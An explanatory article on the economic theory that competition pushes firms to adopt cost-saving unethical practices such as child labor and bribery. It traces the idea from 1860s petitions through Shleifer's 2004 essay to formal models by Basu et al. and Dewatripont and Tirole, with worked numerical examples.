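# The theory that competition spreads cost-saving unethical practices

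## What the theory claims and where it came from

In economics and business ethics, the theory that competition spreads cost-saving unethical practices is an explanation of how conduct that a society condemns becomes normal in an industry. The practices it covers lower a firm's costs, such as employing children or bribing officials to cut a tax bill. A firm that adopts such a practice can lower its prices. Its rivals then have to adopt the practice too, accept a smaller income or close, and some owners will adopt it even though they find it repugnant. The best-known modern statement of the theory is *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), by the Harvard economist Andrei Shleifer, but manufacturers were making much the same complaint in the 1860s.

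The more familiar explanation is greed. On July 24, 1863, the Earl of Shaftesbury, a campaigner against child labor, told the House of Lords what a government commission had just reported about working children. According to the UK Parliament's record, he blamed the evils on "the lust of money". If he was right, the remedy is to have better owners, or at least to shame the current ones. If the theory is right, replacing a greedy owner with a kind one changes little, because the new owner faces the same rivals and prices. The first owner to hire children may well be greedy, but the theory uses competition to explain why the others follow.

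### Four terms

*Willingness to pay for ethics* is the most money an owner, customer, worker or investor will give up so that a firm behaves ethically. A shopper who pays a dollar more for a box of eggs from uncaged hens is willing to pay at least a dollar a box. A factory owner who gives up $10,000 a year by hiring only adults is willing to pay at least $10,000 a year.

A *normal good* is something people buy more of as their income rises. For most households, restaurant meals are a normal good and instant noodles are not. Shleifer assumes, without trying to demonstrate it, that ethical conduct by owners is a normal good, so an owner whose profits shrink will behave less ethically.

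Economists use *rent* to mean profit above what a firm needs to stay in business. The only café in a railway station earns rent because travelers will pay its prices and nobody else can open next door. Shleifer's example is Nike, which earns rent from its brand. A firm that earns rent can spend some of it on good conduct and still survive.

*Intensity of competition* is how easily customers switch to a rival when a firm raises its price. Two gas stations across the road from each other compete intensely, while a lone station in the desert hardly competes at all. Competition becomes more intense when there are more firms or their products are more similar. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) use the term this way in *The Morality of Markets*, equating more intense competition with what economists call more elastic demand.

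The theory depends on what a human owner will give up for the sake of conscience. This now raises a question about AI-run firms, meaning businesses in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions, whoever owns them. It is not obvious what replaces the owner's conscience when software picks the suppliers and sets the prices.

### The potters and the tenth manufacturer

Twenty-six firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned the British government for a law to limit children's work. Karl Marx quotes the petition in *Capital Volume One* (1867), from the 1863 report of the Children's Employment Commission. The firms deplored the evils of the system but thought it impossible to prevent them "by any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers". Marx dates the petition to early 1863, but it is probably a little older. The UK Parliament's record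 of a June 1864 debate shows that the firms also asked for a commission of inquiry, and Parliament had appointed one in 1862.

According to the same debate, the petitioners thought an agreement would fail because only some of the employers would consent to it, a reason Marx's quotation omits. Marx attributes the difficulty to competition. The two explanations fit together, since an employer who stays out of an agreement threatens the others only if he can undersell them. Many employers could have stayed out. The commission counted 180 earthenware and china factories in North Staffordshire, according to the local history page *Scriven's Report on Child Labour in the pottery industry in 1840*, so the 26 firms, however large, were far from the whole trade.

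Manufacturers who employ children have a motive to claim that they have no choice. The petitioners did ask for a law that would bind themselves, which counts in their favor, but a big firm might also expect such a law to hurt its small competitors more. Marx's other example, from the cotton town of Blackburn, gives some support to that suspicion. When the price of cotton rose, the mill owners there agreed to shorten working hours for a fixed period, which ended around November 1871. The wealthier owners, who both spun and wove, used the reduced output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their own workers to agitate for a nine-hour day and promised to help pay for the campaign.

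Marx did not want to excuse the owners, but he concluded in *Capital* that, in general, the treatment of workers does not depend on "the good or ill will of the individual capitalist". He saw competition as a law imposed on each owner from outside. He and Shleifer agree on this one point.

The American economist Henry Carter Adams (1887) turned the complaint into an argument in *Relation of the State to Industrial Action*. Producers and consumers seldom meet, so buyers consider only the quality and price of the goods. Buyers who choose the cheaper goods reward whatever methods made them cheap, and each producer must therefore adopt those methods or leave the business. Adams imagines ten cotton manufacturers. Nine see the harm in long hours for women and children and would gladly end the practice, while the tenth cares only for profit. If the state does not intervene, the nine must adopt the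 tenth's methods, because their cloth sells alongside his and customers do not ask how it was made. The standard of business morals then falls below the character of most people in business.

Adams's evidence is thin, mostly remarks by businessmen. A New York printer told him that he could name the employers responsible for the harsh rules and low wages in the city's printing trade, but that he was powerless to run his own shop differently. Preachers of the day blamed social evils on individual depravity and urged their hearers to reform. Adams pointed out that if this preaching worked, the businessmen with the most delicate consciences would leave the trades that offended them, the unscrupulous would take over, and business would become even less ethical. He thought this had already happened in the ready-made shirt trade.

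Adams's remedy was legislation. If a law keeps children out of factories, manufacturers still compete, but with adult labor. Adams called this raising the "plane" of competition and insisted that it did not reduce competition. He also allowed for exceptions, since some customers refused to wear "dollar-shirts" and paid enough for their own shirts to cover decent wages, and a few firms could survive by selling to buyers who cared more about quality than price.

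A century later, the economist William Baumol brought the argument into modern market theory. He had already compared Adam Smith and Marx on the subject in *Smith vs. Marx on Business Morality and the Social Interest* (1976). *Perfect Markets and Easy Virtue* (1991), which he wrote with Sue Anne Batey Blackman, concerns perfect competition, the textbook case where so many firms sell the same product that none of them earns any rent. Economists usually treat that case as the ideal of efficiency. Baumol and Batey Blackman propose that it also encourages lower-quality products and makes it hard for firms to be socially responsible. Adams wanted factory laws, but they looked to pricing devices, such as a tax on pollution, the standard example, which makes the polluting method more expensive than the clean one.

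### The view that commerce improves manners

Many eighteenth-century writers had expected the reverse. Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of Laws* (1748), thought it almost a general rule that commerce and agreeable manners go together. Hirschman (1982), in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society*, collects similar statements from the historian William Robertson, the philosopher Condorcet and the pamphleteer Thomas Paine, and calls this view the *doux commerce* (gentle commerce) thesis.

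Few of them explained how the improvement would come about. The most detailed account Hirschman could find is in a handbook of commerce by Samuel Ricard, first published in 1704. Ricard argued that a merchant lives on credit and credit depends on reputation, so he avoids vice, or at least avoids being seen at it. Adam Smith gave a different explanation in *Of Police*, part of his Glasgow lectures. He argued that commerce and manufactures give common people better wages and free them from dependence on great households, and that someone who can earn an honest living will not risk robbing travelers. He said Edinburgh had serious crimes every year, while Glasgow, where almost nobody kept more than one servant, could go several years without any. The comparison is loose and concerns crime by the poor, not the conduct of firms, but Shleifer later takes up the idea that prosperity makes people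 behave better.

Ricard and Adams disagree less than they seem to. Ricard's merchant behaves well because the people he deals with can see what he does and remember it, whereas Adams's cotton manufacturer sells to strangers who see only the cloth. Adams himself accepted that honesty may be the best policy where a service is personal and the provider's character is visible. A reputation for cheating customers drives them away. But when the harm falls on a child in a distant mill or a treasury that loses its tariff, the customer is not the one harmed and may even gain through a lower price.

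Montesquieu also wrote, in the same passage, that the laws of commerce polish barbarous morals but corrupt the purest ones. The historical study *Commerce and Its Discontents (bis)* finds that eighteenth-century French writers were much more divided than the *doux commerce* label suggests.

Hirschman contrasts the gentle-commerce writers with critics who believed that markets wear away the values they depend on. One of these critics was the economist Fred Hirsch, who argued in 1976 that capitalism was using up a stock of truthfulness, trust and restraint inherited from earlier societies. His argument differs from the theory of Shleifer and Adams because it is about people coming to care less. Adams's nine manufacturers care as much at the end as at the beginning, but they can't afford to act on it. A law that relieves the pressure should be enough for people whose values are intact, but it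 may disappoint if the values have gone.

### Shleifer's version

Shleifer's article is a short essay without a formal model or data of its own. It applies one line of reasoning to five practices: child labor, corruption, excessive executive pay, the manipulation of reported earnings, and commercial activities by universities. He argues that the first four cut costs, while the universities' ventures raise revenue. He acknowledges the influence of Gary Becker's 1957 study of discrimination. Becker had argued that an employer who turns away good workers because of their race loses profit, and that competition makes this loss harder to afford. Shleifer applies the same reasoning to preferences that people admire, such as ethical scruples, which competition also makes harder to keep when they are costly.

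Shleifer distinguishes what a society condemns from what is inefficient, meaning what leaves people worse off on the whole. The two often coincide. People condemn corruption because officials should not abuse a public trust, and a society does work better when its government is fair. But some norms have outlived their purpose, as Shleifer thinks the old prohibition on lending at interest has. Others do harm in poor conditions. Where a family would be malnourished without a child's wages, for example, a norm against child labor may hurt the child. Still other norms, in his view, serve a narrow interest, such as "Buy American" campaigns and the living wage, which he attributes to labor unions looking after their members, or express bigotry, such as racism and antisemitism. Many readers would dispute his example of the living wage, but the distinction does not depend on it. The theory predicts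 that condemned conduct will spread when it saves money, but whether that does damage has to be judged case by case.

Shleifer considers three ways of stopping it and doubts that any of them is enough. Market pressure may come too late, since most people want cheaper shoes now and do not ask who made them. Moral persuasion can work on a rich firm such as Nike, but seldom on a firm that earns no economic rent. Regulation tends to fail against cost-cutting competition, especially where the state is weak. He calls the conclusion up to this point "fairly depressing", but adds that competition is also the main source of economic growth. He expects richer societies to pay more for ethical behavior, both through private choices and through better enforcement, and to adopt less tribal ideas of what is ethical. He is less sure of this in the abstract, where he writes that competition "might be good"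 for ethical behavior in the long run, than in the last sentence, where he writes that it is "likely" to promote it. He does not estimate how long that would take.

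## How one firm's saving puts pressure on its rivals

When one firm's saving lowers the market price, its rivals' response depends on how far the price falls. An invented town with ten shoemakers, modeled on Adams's ten cotton manufacturers, illustrates this with dollar figures.

### Ten shoemakers

Suppose ten shoemakers each sell 10,000 pairs of shoes a year. A pair costs $20 to make with adult labor and $18 with child labor. At first all ten employ only adults and charge $21 a pair, so each owner makes a profit of $10,000 a year.

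Then one of them hires children. If he keeps his price the same, his income rises to $30,000. He may do better by undercutting the others. At $20.20 he makes $2.20 on each pair, so he earns more than $30,000 if he sells more than about 13,600 pairs, and his nine rivals' customers buy 90,000 pairs between them. The rivals match his price to keep those customers. Suppose each shop then goes back to selling 10,000 pairs. The next owner who hires children has the same reason to undercut, and the price keeps falling.

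| Price of a pair | Owner's income with adult labor | Owner's income with child labor | Yearly cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $21.00 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| $20.20 | $2,000 | $22,000 | $20,000 |
| $19.00 | $10,000 loss | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The last column never changes, because refusing always costs $2 on each of 10,000 pairs, or $20,000. But the income an owner could earn shrinks as the price falls. At $21, an owner who refuses gives up two-thirds of the $30,000 she could have earned. At $20.20 she gives up about nine-tenths of what she could have earned, and at $19 refusing costs twice the most she could earn.

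Suppose all ten eventually switch and the price settles at $19. Each owner then earns $10,000, the same as at $21 with adult labor, and the whole saving has gone to the customers. If a law banned child labor in all ten workshops and the price went back to $21, the owners would lose little, perhaps a few sales at the higher price. The Staffordshire potters were in a similar position, if they were honest in their petition. A firm that gave up child labor on its own would have lost money, but a law that bound all of them could have cost each one far less.

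### Shrinking incomes and closing firms

At a price of $20.20, an owner who employs adults still makes a profit and isn't forced to change, but she may decide that she can't support a family on $2,000 a year and hire children instead. This is the *income channel*, in which competition lowers owners' incomes and poorer owners spend less on ethical conduct. At $19 her preferences matter much less, because she has to hire children or close unless she has other money to cover the loss. This is the *exit channel*. It begins when the price falls below $20 and a workshop that employs adults no longer meets the *break-even constraint*, the requirement that a firm's price at least cover its cost.

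Shleifer does not separate the pressure of lost income from the threat of closure. He states his general argument in terms of falling income, but when he comes to child labor he writes that competitors must hire children or "be driven out of business", and adds the milder version in parentheses. The distinction matters because the two pressures depend on different assumptions. Lost income leads to less ethical conduct only if such conduct is a normal good, meaning that people choose less of it when their income falls. The threat of closure applies however much an owner values ethics, because every firm has to cover its costs.

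The idea that money makes people more honest is at least as old as Plato. First Things' *Does Economic Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* compares Shleifer's assumption with Cephalus's remark in the *Republic* that the great blessing of wealth is having no occasion to deceive or defraud. But Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, calls the claim that wealthier people are more ethical debatable, and experiments with shoppers have had conflicting results. Bartling, Valero and Weber, in *The causal effect of income on market social responsibility*, raised some participants' incomes and found that they bought more of the responsible products. In a laboratory experiment by Jana Friedrichsen, rich consumers chose the responsible product significantly less often than poor ones (abstract in Club Troppo's *Who buys social responsibility*, 2017).

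Evidence from companies is more relevant to how owners behave than evidence from shoppers. In *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness*, Hong, Kubik and Scheinkman looked at the Internet bubble, when firms that had been short of finance could suddenly get it more easily. Their social responsibility temporarily improved compared with that of firms that had never been short, as the income channel predicts. But the managers of a listed company are mostly spending other people's money, so their generosity may be poor evidence of how much of her own money an owner would give up. If the income channel is weak or absent, as in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, more intense competition need not worsen the conduct of firms that still make a profit.

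Basu, McGavock and Zhang (2013), in *When Competition Corrupts*, isolate the exit channel. In their model every firm is supposed to spend a fixed sum, *L*, on environmental safeguards, but can avoid the expense with a bribe, which they set at zero to keep the algebra simple. The firms sell identical products, and each decides how much to produce in light of what the others produce. Let *a* be the highest price any customer would pay, *c* the cost of making one more unit, and *b* the amount by which the price drops for each extra unit on the market. With *n* firms, each one earns the following before it pays for safeguards:

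(*a* − *c*)² / *b*(*n* + 1)²

An honest firm can stay in business only while this is at least *L*. Solving for *n* gives the largest number of firms at which honesty is affordable:

*n*\* = (*a* − *c*) / √(*bL*) − 1

If *a* − *c* is $100, *b* is $1 and the safeguards cost $100, the threshold is nine firms. In an industry of four, each firm earns $400 before paying for safeguards, and an honest one keeps $300. In an industry of nine, each firm earns $100, so an honest one breaks even. With ten firms, each earns about $83, so an honest firm loses about $17 while a bribing firm keeps all $83.

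The honest firms therefore vanish all at once. The jump remains when Basu and colleagues replace the model's two extreme types with people who range from wholly amoral to incorruptible. Below the threshold, the share of firms that bribe is the share of people who mind bribery less than they mind paying *L*, and above it every firm bribes. Because people's scruples in this model do not depend on their incomes, conduct does not worsen gradually before the threshold. If scruples did depend on income, some owners would give in earlier.

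The result also requires at least *n*\* people who are willing to bribe. If there are fewer, they can't fill the market by themselves, and some honest firms survive. Likewise, a single unscrupulous shoemaker who can make only 10,000 pairs will not ruin nine others.

Basu and colleagues took the idea from India's ration shops, which receive cheap grain from the government to sell to poor households at a low price. A fully honest shopkeeper's margin is too small to make the business worth running, and many shopkeepers illegally sell the grain at the higher market price instead. The example illustrates the break-even constraint, but it fits a theory about competition awkwardly because the low price comes from the government's scheme rather than from rival shops.

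### From child labor to universities

Child labor is the case closest to the shoemakers, but Shleifer points out that families also compete with one another, for food or for status. If some parents send their children to work, the extra wages let them outbid their neighbors for whatever is scarce, and the neighbors may then feel they have to send their own children. Competition among families therefore helps supply workshop owners with children to hire.

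Bribery fits the theory only when the bribe saves money. In a 1993 article, Shleifer and Robert Vishny call this corruption *with theft*, because the official lets the briber pay the government less than he owes. An importer who pays a $300 bribe instead of $1,000 in customs duty saves $700, so he can undersell an importer who pays the duty. Corruption *without theft* raises the briber's costs. If a permit has an official fee of $100 and the clerk demands another $50 for himself, the applicant pays $150 and is at a disadvantage to a rival who finds an honest clerk.

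Lecture slides in the University of Oslo's *Corruption* quote another example from the 1993 article: if all the landlords in a city can bribe their way out of paying taxes, those who pay their taxes will not survive. Such bribes are also hard to detect because the landlord and the tax official both gain, so neither has a reason to go to the police. The applicant who paid $150 for a $100 permit, by contrast, has a reason to complain.

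Alexeev and Song (2010), in *Corruption and Product Market Competition*, explain why the distinction between extortion and cost-reducing bribes matters when measuring how competition affects bribery. Officials who extort money take it from a firm's rents, so extortion is likely to be more common where artificial barriers keep competition weak. A bribe that cuts a firm's costs is worth paying even when there are no rents to share. More competition could therefore reduce extortion while increasing cost-reducing bribery, and a measure that combines the two could rise or fall. Alexeev and Song used a World Bank survey of several thousand firms, most of them questioned between 2002 and 2005, and they think the answers mainly reflect cost-reducing bribes. Firms with more competitors paid a larger percentage of their sales in bribes. The link was sometimes weaker with other measures of competition,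 but they found no sign of the opposite relationship.

Extortion is common even though it raises firms' costs. Shleifer attributes this to competition among officials for their jobs. In some countries senior officials auction off the posts that offer the best opportunities for taking bribes. Suppose a customs post pays $10,000 a year and an official can collect another $40,000 in bribes. A candidate who plans to take bribes can bid far more for the post than one who intends to live on the salary. The exit channel therefore applies to people as well as firms, because the honest candidate is outbid however firm his principles.

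Competition among officials can also lower bribes. According to the University of Oslo slides, when several officials can issue the same permit, applicants go to whoever charges least, and the bribe falls toward zero. Officials have to collect more when they compete for a post rather than for applicants.

In the next two cases the firm saves on its cost of capital, which is what it gives up to raise money from investors. A company that needs $10 million has to issue a million new shares at $10 each, but only half a million at $20, so existing shareholders keep more of the company when its share price is inflated. They can also sell while the price is high, and the company can use its overpriced shares to buy other companies.

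Shleifer applies this to executive pay during the technology bubble. If some executives are unusually good at raising investors' hopes, companies will bid against one another to hire them, and their pay will soar even if they add nothing to profits. The usual explanation for such pay is that greedy executives take advantage of weak boards. Shleifer accepts that this is partly true but finds it equally plausible that shareholders were happy to pay, and he offers little evidence for choosing between the two. This example also fits the theory less neatly than child labor does, since a huge salary is itself an expense, which firms accept because they expect to save more on capital.

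A company can also inflate its share price with accounting that makes its earnings look higher. Many technology firms published "pro forma" earnings, which did not follow the standard accounting rules and tended to be considerably higher than earnings that did. Other firms raised the returns they assumed on their pension funds. Firms that avoided these practices looked worse by comparison. A low share price made it more expensive to raise capital, which could cause young companies that relied on issuing shares, including many technology firms, to fail. It could also lead to a mature company being taken over by a rival with a higher share price. Shleifer cites research showing that companies tended to report especially good earnings just before they made acquisitions and just before their executives exercised stock options. The timing before acquisitions supports his argument about competition,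 but greed explains the timing before stock option exercises at least as well.

Universities are an unusual case because their commercial ventures bring in revenue, and no price has to fall. Shleifer takes the example from Derek Bok, a former president of Harvard, who worried about profitable athletics, commercial research and online courses. A university that earns money this way can spend it on better professors, housing and laboratories, and its rivals must find similar sums or lose faculty and students. The pressure on them comes from having to spend more, rather than from falling prices as it does for shoemakers. A university that holds back is more likely to slip down the rankings than to close, so the pressure acts more slowly. The richest universities can resist longest because their endowments protect them, roughly as a famous brand protects Nike.

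### Why the same pressure acts on prejudice

The shoemakers' figures would be the same if the owner's motive were bad. Suppose prejudice in the town has pushed Black workers' wages below those of equally productive white workers. An owner who hires only white workers spends $20 to make a pair of shoes, while an owner who hires Black workers spends $18. Refusing to hire Black workers costs the first owner $20,000 a year, and she becomes less able to afford this as the price of shoes falls.

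Shleifer borrowed this argument from Gary Becker, who made it in 1957. Becker expected competition in the product market to drive out discrimination in the long run, according to Black's *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* (1999). According to the Open University's teaching material, new firms enter, the price falls, and the discriminating firms eventually close because their costs are higher. If barriers keep new firms out, the discriminating firms can carry on.

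On this view, competition removes any preference that costs an owner money, whether other people admire it or despise it. Economists have often cited the case of discrimination as a point in favor of markets. Anyone who does so has to explain why competition wouldn't also remove scruples about child labor.

Becker's limits on his own argument also apply to scruples. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), he said that the outcome depends on how prejudice is distributed among potential employers and on how firms produce. A few unprejudiced employers can take over a market if they can grow without their unit costs rising, but not if each is stuck at a small size. He also thought that prejudiced workers and customers were far more important sources of discrimination than employers, and he saw no reason to expect competition to remove their prejudice unless enough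 firms could specialize in serving or employing separate groups. Kevin Murphy explains in Chicago Booth Review's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* (2015) that customers who refuse to deal with a Black employee pay higher prices, and so subsidize the discrimination themselves. Similarly, customers who insist on adult-made shoes and pay $2 more for them would keep an adult-labor workshop open, because competition puts pressure only on tastes that the owner has to pay for.

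The economist Alex Tabarrok reports that the sociologist Devah Pager found that employers who discriminated were more likely to go out of business. Pager cautioned that the extra wage bill may not be the cause, because employers who discriminate may also hire on gut feeling, and that habit alone could make a firm fail.

### Practices that nobody chose for profit

The shoemaker who hired children wanted the $2, and his rivals understood why he could undercut them. The economist Armen Alchian showed that the argument doesn't depend on owners knowing what they are doing. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), he argued that firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever their owners intended.

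He asks the reader to imagine thousands of travelers who set out from Chicago and pick their roads at random. Only one road has gas stations. Soon only the people on that road are still traveling, although none of them knew about the gas. If someone moves the gas to another road, the pattern of travel changes even though no traveler has changed course.

In Alchian's other example, wages rise and a researcher asks businessmen whether they have cut their workforces in response. They all say no. The average firm may still come to use less labor, because firms that happened to use less of it now have lower costs and are more likely to survive. Similarly, one of the ten shoemakers might have hired children as a favor to their parents, with no thought of saving money. If he is still in business at $19 and the owners who employed adults are not, child labor has become the custom of the trade even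 though no one chose it for profit. Owners' explanations are therefore weak evidence about why a practice is common.

Imitation speeds this up. People in business seldom know exactly why a competitor succeeds, so they copy whatever the successful firms have in common. Alchian thought many business conventions, such as standard markups and accounting ratios, began as copies of practices that had once worked. A newcomer to the shoe trade could hire children because every prosperous workshop does, without calculating the saving.

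Alchian's argument applies only if some firm tries the practice. He wrote that how common a behavior becomes depends on both how likely it is to appear and how likely it is to survive once it has. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, so ten shoemakers who all find child labor unthinkable can go on employing only adults indefinitely. But one newcomer willing to employ children may be enough to start the process, if he can expand.

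Firms also survive partly by luck. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to match coins, and each pair stops once the players are back to even. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Some firms will last a century through similar luck. A practice that is common among old and successful firms may therefore have saved them no money, so blaming competition for it requires separate evidence that it did.

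### What the argument needs

The practice first has to save money overall. A child who earns 40% of an adult's wage costs less per shoe than an adult if she makes half as many shoes. If she makes only a third as many, she costs more per shoe, and a purely selfish owner would not hire her.

For one firm's saving to hurt its rivals, the price also has to fall. The nine other shoemakers suffered because they had to follow the price down to $20.20, which is most likely when customers see little difference between firms' products. Thanassoulis calls these mass markets and contrasts them with niche markets, where a firm that loses customers to a newcomer may do better to raise its price and sell to the loyal customers who remain. Studies of American credit cards, for example, found interest rates well above the banks' cost of funds even though hundreds of banks issued cards. In a niche market,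 one firm's saving may have little effect on its rivals' income.

Thanassoulis also models how two firms in a mass market affect each other's conduct. If one owner becomes more scrupulous, her costs rise and she raises her price. Her competitor can then raise his own price and earn more on each sale. Since fines in the model take a share of profits, he now has more to lose if the regulator catches him, so he misbehaves less. If she instead becomes less scrupulous, he lowers his price and misbehaves more. Neither effect depends on owners feeling poorer.

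The risk of a penalty can also cancel the saving. A shoemaker who saves $20,000 a year by hiring children gains nothing on average if he faces a one-in-ten chance each year of a $200,000 fine.

Finally, the firms must earn little rent. Suppose one of the ten has a well-known name that lets her charge $24 when the others charge $19. She makes $40,000 a year with adult labor and could make $60,000 with children. Refusing to hire children costs her $20,000, as it does the others, but like Nike, she can comfortably afford it. She may still hire them for the extra money, but her rivals' prices would not excuse it.

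## Models in which more competition does not worsen conduct

In the shoemakers' town, refusing to hire children cost an owner $20,000 a year whether shoes sold for $21 or $19. An owner who would pay that for a clear conscience at $21 has no obvious reason to stop at $19, as long as she can still cover her costs. Dewatripont and Tirole, in the *Journal of Political Economy*, set out three assumptions under which the intensity of competition has no effect on how ethically firms behave. Thanassoulis adds fines and different kinds of moral dilemma, and finds that more competition worsens conduct in some markets and improves it in others.

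### Why demand drops out

Each owner in Dewatripont and Tirole's model chooses a price, *p*, and a level of ethics, *a*. Better conduct brings a social benefit of *W*(*a*) on every unit sold, such as less pollution per ton of steel. It can also raise the firm's cost per unit, *c*(*a*), and it may make each unit worth less to the customer, by *φ*(*a*). A patient who wants a fake sick note is worse off when the doctor is honest, so *φ* rises with *a*. For a shopper who likes fair-trade coffee, *φ* falls as *a* rises, and for a shopper who doesn't know how the coffee was grown, it stays at zero. The owner cares about her profit plus *α* times the social benefit. An *α* of 0.5 means she would give up 50 cents of profit to do a dollar's worth of good.

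Suppose she raises *a* slightly and adjusts her price so that customers find her offer exactly as attractive as before. Her sales stay the same. On each sale she gives up *c*′(*a*) in extra cost and *φ*′(*a*) in compensation to the customer, where the prime mark means the effect of a small increase in *a*. In return she gets *αW*′(*a*) in moral satisfaction. All three amounts apply to every unit she sells, so the number of units cancels out. She keeps raising *a* until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

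*αW*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *φ*′(*a*)

This condition does not include demand, so the owner's choice depends on her conscience, her costs and her customers' attitudes, but not on how many rivals she has or how readily her customers would leave.

For example, suppose a product costs $10 to make, plus whatever the owner spends per unit on treating her workers decently. Let *a* be that spending in dollars, and suppose customers don't notice it, so *φ* is zero. If *W* is 2√*a* and *α* is 0.5, the condition becomes 0.5/√*a* = 1, which gives *a* = 0.25. Spending 25 cents a unit is worth 50 cents to her, a net gain of 25 cents. Spending 16 or 36 cents would give her a net gain of 24 cents. She would spend the same amount per unit at a price of $12 as at $10.50.

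When competition makes it easier for customers to switch, an owner who raises her price to cover the cost of good conduct loses more of them. But competition also shrinks her markup, so she loses less profit on each customer who leaves. Suppose she sells 1,000 units and wants to spend another 10 cents on each, adding it to her price. She might earn $10 a unit and lose 1% of her customers where competition is weak, or earn $1 a unit and lose 10% of them where it is intense. Either way, she loses $100 in profit. The losses are equal because an owner raises her price until another 10 cents would gain her as much from the customers who stay as it would lose her from those who leave, and 10 cents on 1,000 units is $100.

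Dewatripont and Tirole discuss earlier, more pessimistic results from Dufwenberg and colleagues (2011) and Sobel (2015), who found conditions under which people who care about others behave in highly competitive markets just as selfish people would. In those models, a trader can help or harm others only by changing the market price or the amounts that others trade, and a single small trader can change neither. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, an owner can change how she makes her own goods, however small her firm is.

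The result requires the owner's moral concern to grow in proportion to her sales, so that she minds two tons of pollution twice as much as one. The cost of better conduct must also grow in proportion to sales, and she must be free to change her price. Under these assumptions, the result holds whether firms compete by setting prices or quantities, and even if they tacitly collude. Dewatripont and Tirole also cite a market experiment by Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in which more competition did not reduce concern for outsiders.

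### The replacement excuse

People who defend a questionable trade often argue that refusing to take part is pointless because someone else will take their place. Arms dealers use this *replacement excuse* to justify selling to dictators, and Dewatripont and Tirole report a version from livestock farmers, who say that if they stopped caging animals, their customers would import cheaper and less humane meat.

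Whether the excuse is sound depends partly on who sets the price. For example, two doctors might share 100 patients and earn $40 above cost on each. A fake sick note is worth $10 to a patient, and patients go to whichever doctor offers the better deal. Each doctor would give up $25 to prevent one fake note, no matter which of them writes it.

Suppose first that a regulator sets the fee. If both doctors refuse to write fake notes, each has 50 patients and earns $2,000. A doctor who started writing them would attract the other 50 patients and earn another $2,000, but she would also be responsible for 100 fake notes, which bother her as much as losing $2,500. So she stays honest. If the other doctor already writes fake notes, she loses all her patients by refusing, and the town still gets 100 fake notes. If she writes them too, she earns $2,000 and the total stays at 100, so the excuse is factually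 correct in that case. The same two doctors could therefore both stay honest or both write fake notes, which is one of Dewatripont and Tirole's results for fixed prices.

If the doctors can set their own fees, the honest doctor can undercut her rival by slightly more than $10, and patients will prefer the cheaper visit to the fake note. She earns nearly $30 on each of 100 patients, and nobody gets a fake note. By giving up some of her markup, she can refuse without losing the patient, which the excuse assumed was impossible. She is willing to because honesty is worth $25 a patient to her and costs her about $10.

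These doctors care about the total number of fake notes, so they would be persuaded by the excuse when it is true. Other people care only about the harm they personally cause. Dewatripont and Tirole's main result holds for both kinds of owner, so it does not require anyone to reject the excuse.

There is some evidence that people act on it. In an experiment by Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), which Dewatripont and Tirole describe, some participants chose individually between €10 and saving a mouse. Others were in groups of eight, and the mouse had a chance of surviving only if all eight gave up the money. Many more people kept the €10 in the groups than when choosing individually. The participants had no customers and set no prices, so their situation resembles that of the doctors with the fixed fee. Bartling and Özdemir (2023) found that the excuse was less common where there was a strong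 social norm against the act.

### Fixed prices and fixed moral costs

If a regulator or a franchise owner sets the price, an owner can't compensate customers for good conduct. Her condition becomes:

*αW*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *φ*′(*a*) × *s* × (*p* − *c*)

Here *s* is the share of her customers who would leave if her offer became $1 worse. An owner who sets her own price chooses a markup, *p* − *c*, equal to 1/*s*, at least when the firms are alike and everyone buys from one of them. The last two terms then disappear, leaving the original condition. With a fixed price, the markup can't fall as *s* rises. Suppose ethics costs the firm nothing but costs the customer a dollar for each unit of *a*, with *W* and *α* as before. If *s* is 0.1 and the markup is $10, the owner again chooses *a* = 0.25. If customers then become twice as ready to switch, *a* falls to about 0.06.

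Competition therefore does worsen conduct when prices are fixed and customers gain from misconduct. If customers prefer ethical firms, *φ*′ is negative and competition improves conduct, because with prices fixed, firms can attract business only by behaving well.

A higher fixed fee has the same effect as more competition. If the regulator doubled the doctors' markup, each patient would be worth more to them, so they would have more reason to please patients with fake notes. Under the income channel, a higher fee would have the opposite effect, because better-paid doctors should be more willing to give up income to stay honest.

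French prescribing offers some support for the model. Some French patients thought generic drugs were inferior to branded ones. Until the mid-1990s, doctors lost nothing by prescribing the branded drugs these patients preferred, and generics had only about 2% of the market. According to Dewatripont and Tirole, a reform that rewarded doctors for prescribing generics worked especially well with general practitioners, whose patients are more loyal than specialists' patients. Doctors with loyal patients face weaker competition, so this pattern fits the model, although the two groups of doctors also differ in other ways.

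The other two assumptions can also fail. Some owners object to an act in itself, however many people it affects. Philosophers call this view *deontological*, as opposed to the *consequentialist* view that only results matter. If an owner's moral satisfaction does not depend on how much she sells, it matters more relative to profit when she sells less. In the example with 2√*a*, halving her sales would quadruple the amount she spends on ethics per unit. More competition can then improve or worsen conduct. Conduct should improve if new licenses divide the same customers among more firms, and worsen if stricter antitrust enforcement leads each firm to produce more.

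A fixed cost of good conduct has the opposite effect. If an owner's concern grows with her sales but she has to pay for an inspector or a filter however much she sells, halving her sales doubles the cost per unit. In the same example, she would choose only a quarter as much ethics. The safeguards in Basu and colleagues' bribery model are a fixed cost of this kind, which is one reason more firms lead to worse conduct there.

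### Firms that cannot cover their costs

An owner can also lose control of her price because she has no markup left to give up. Suppose a more scrupulous owner, whose *α* is 1, sells the same product that costs $10 plus *a*. She wants to spend $1 a unit on her workers, so her cost is $11, while the owner with an *α* of 0.5 has a cost of $10.25. At a price of $12, both can spend what they want. If the price falls to $10.50, the more scrupulous owner can spend at most 50 cents without making a loss, and at $10.25 she can spend at most 25 cents, the amount her rival chooses freely.

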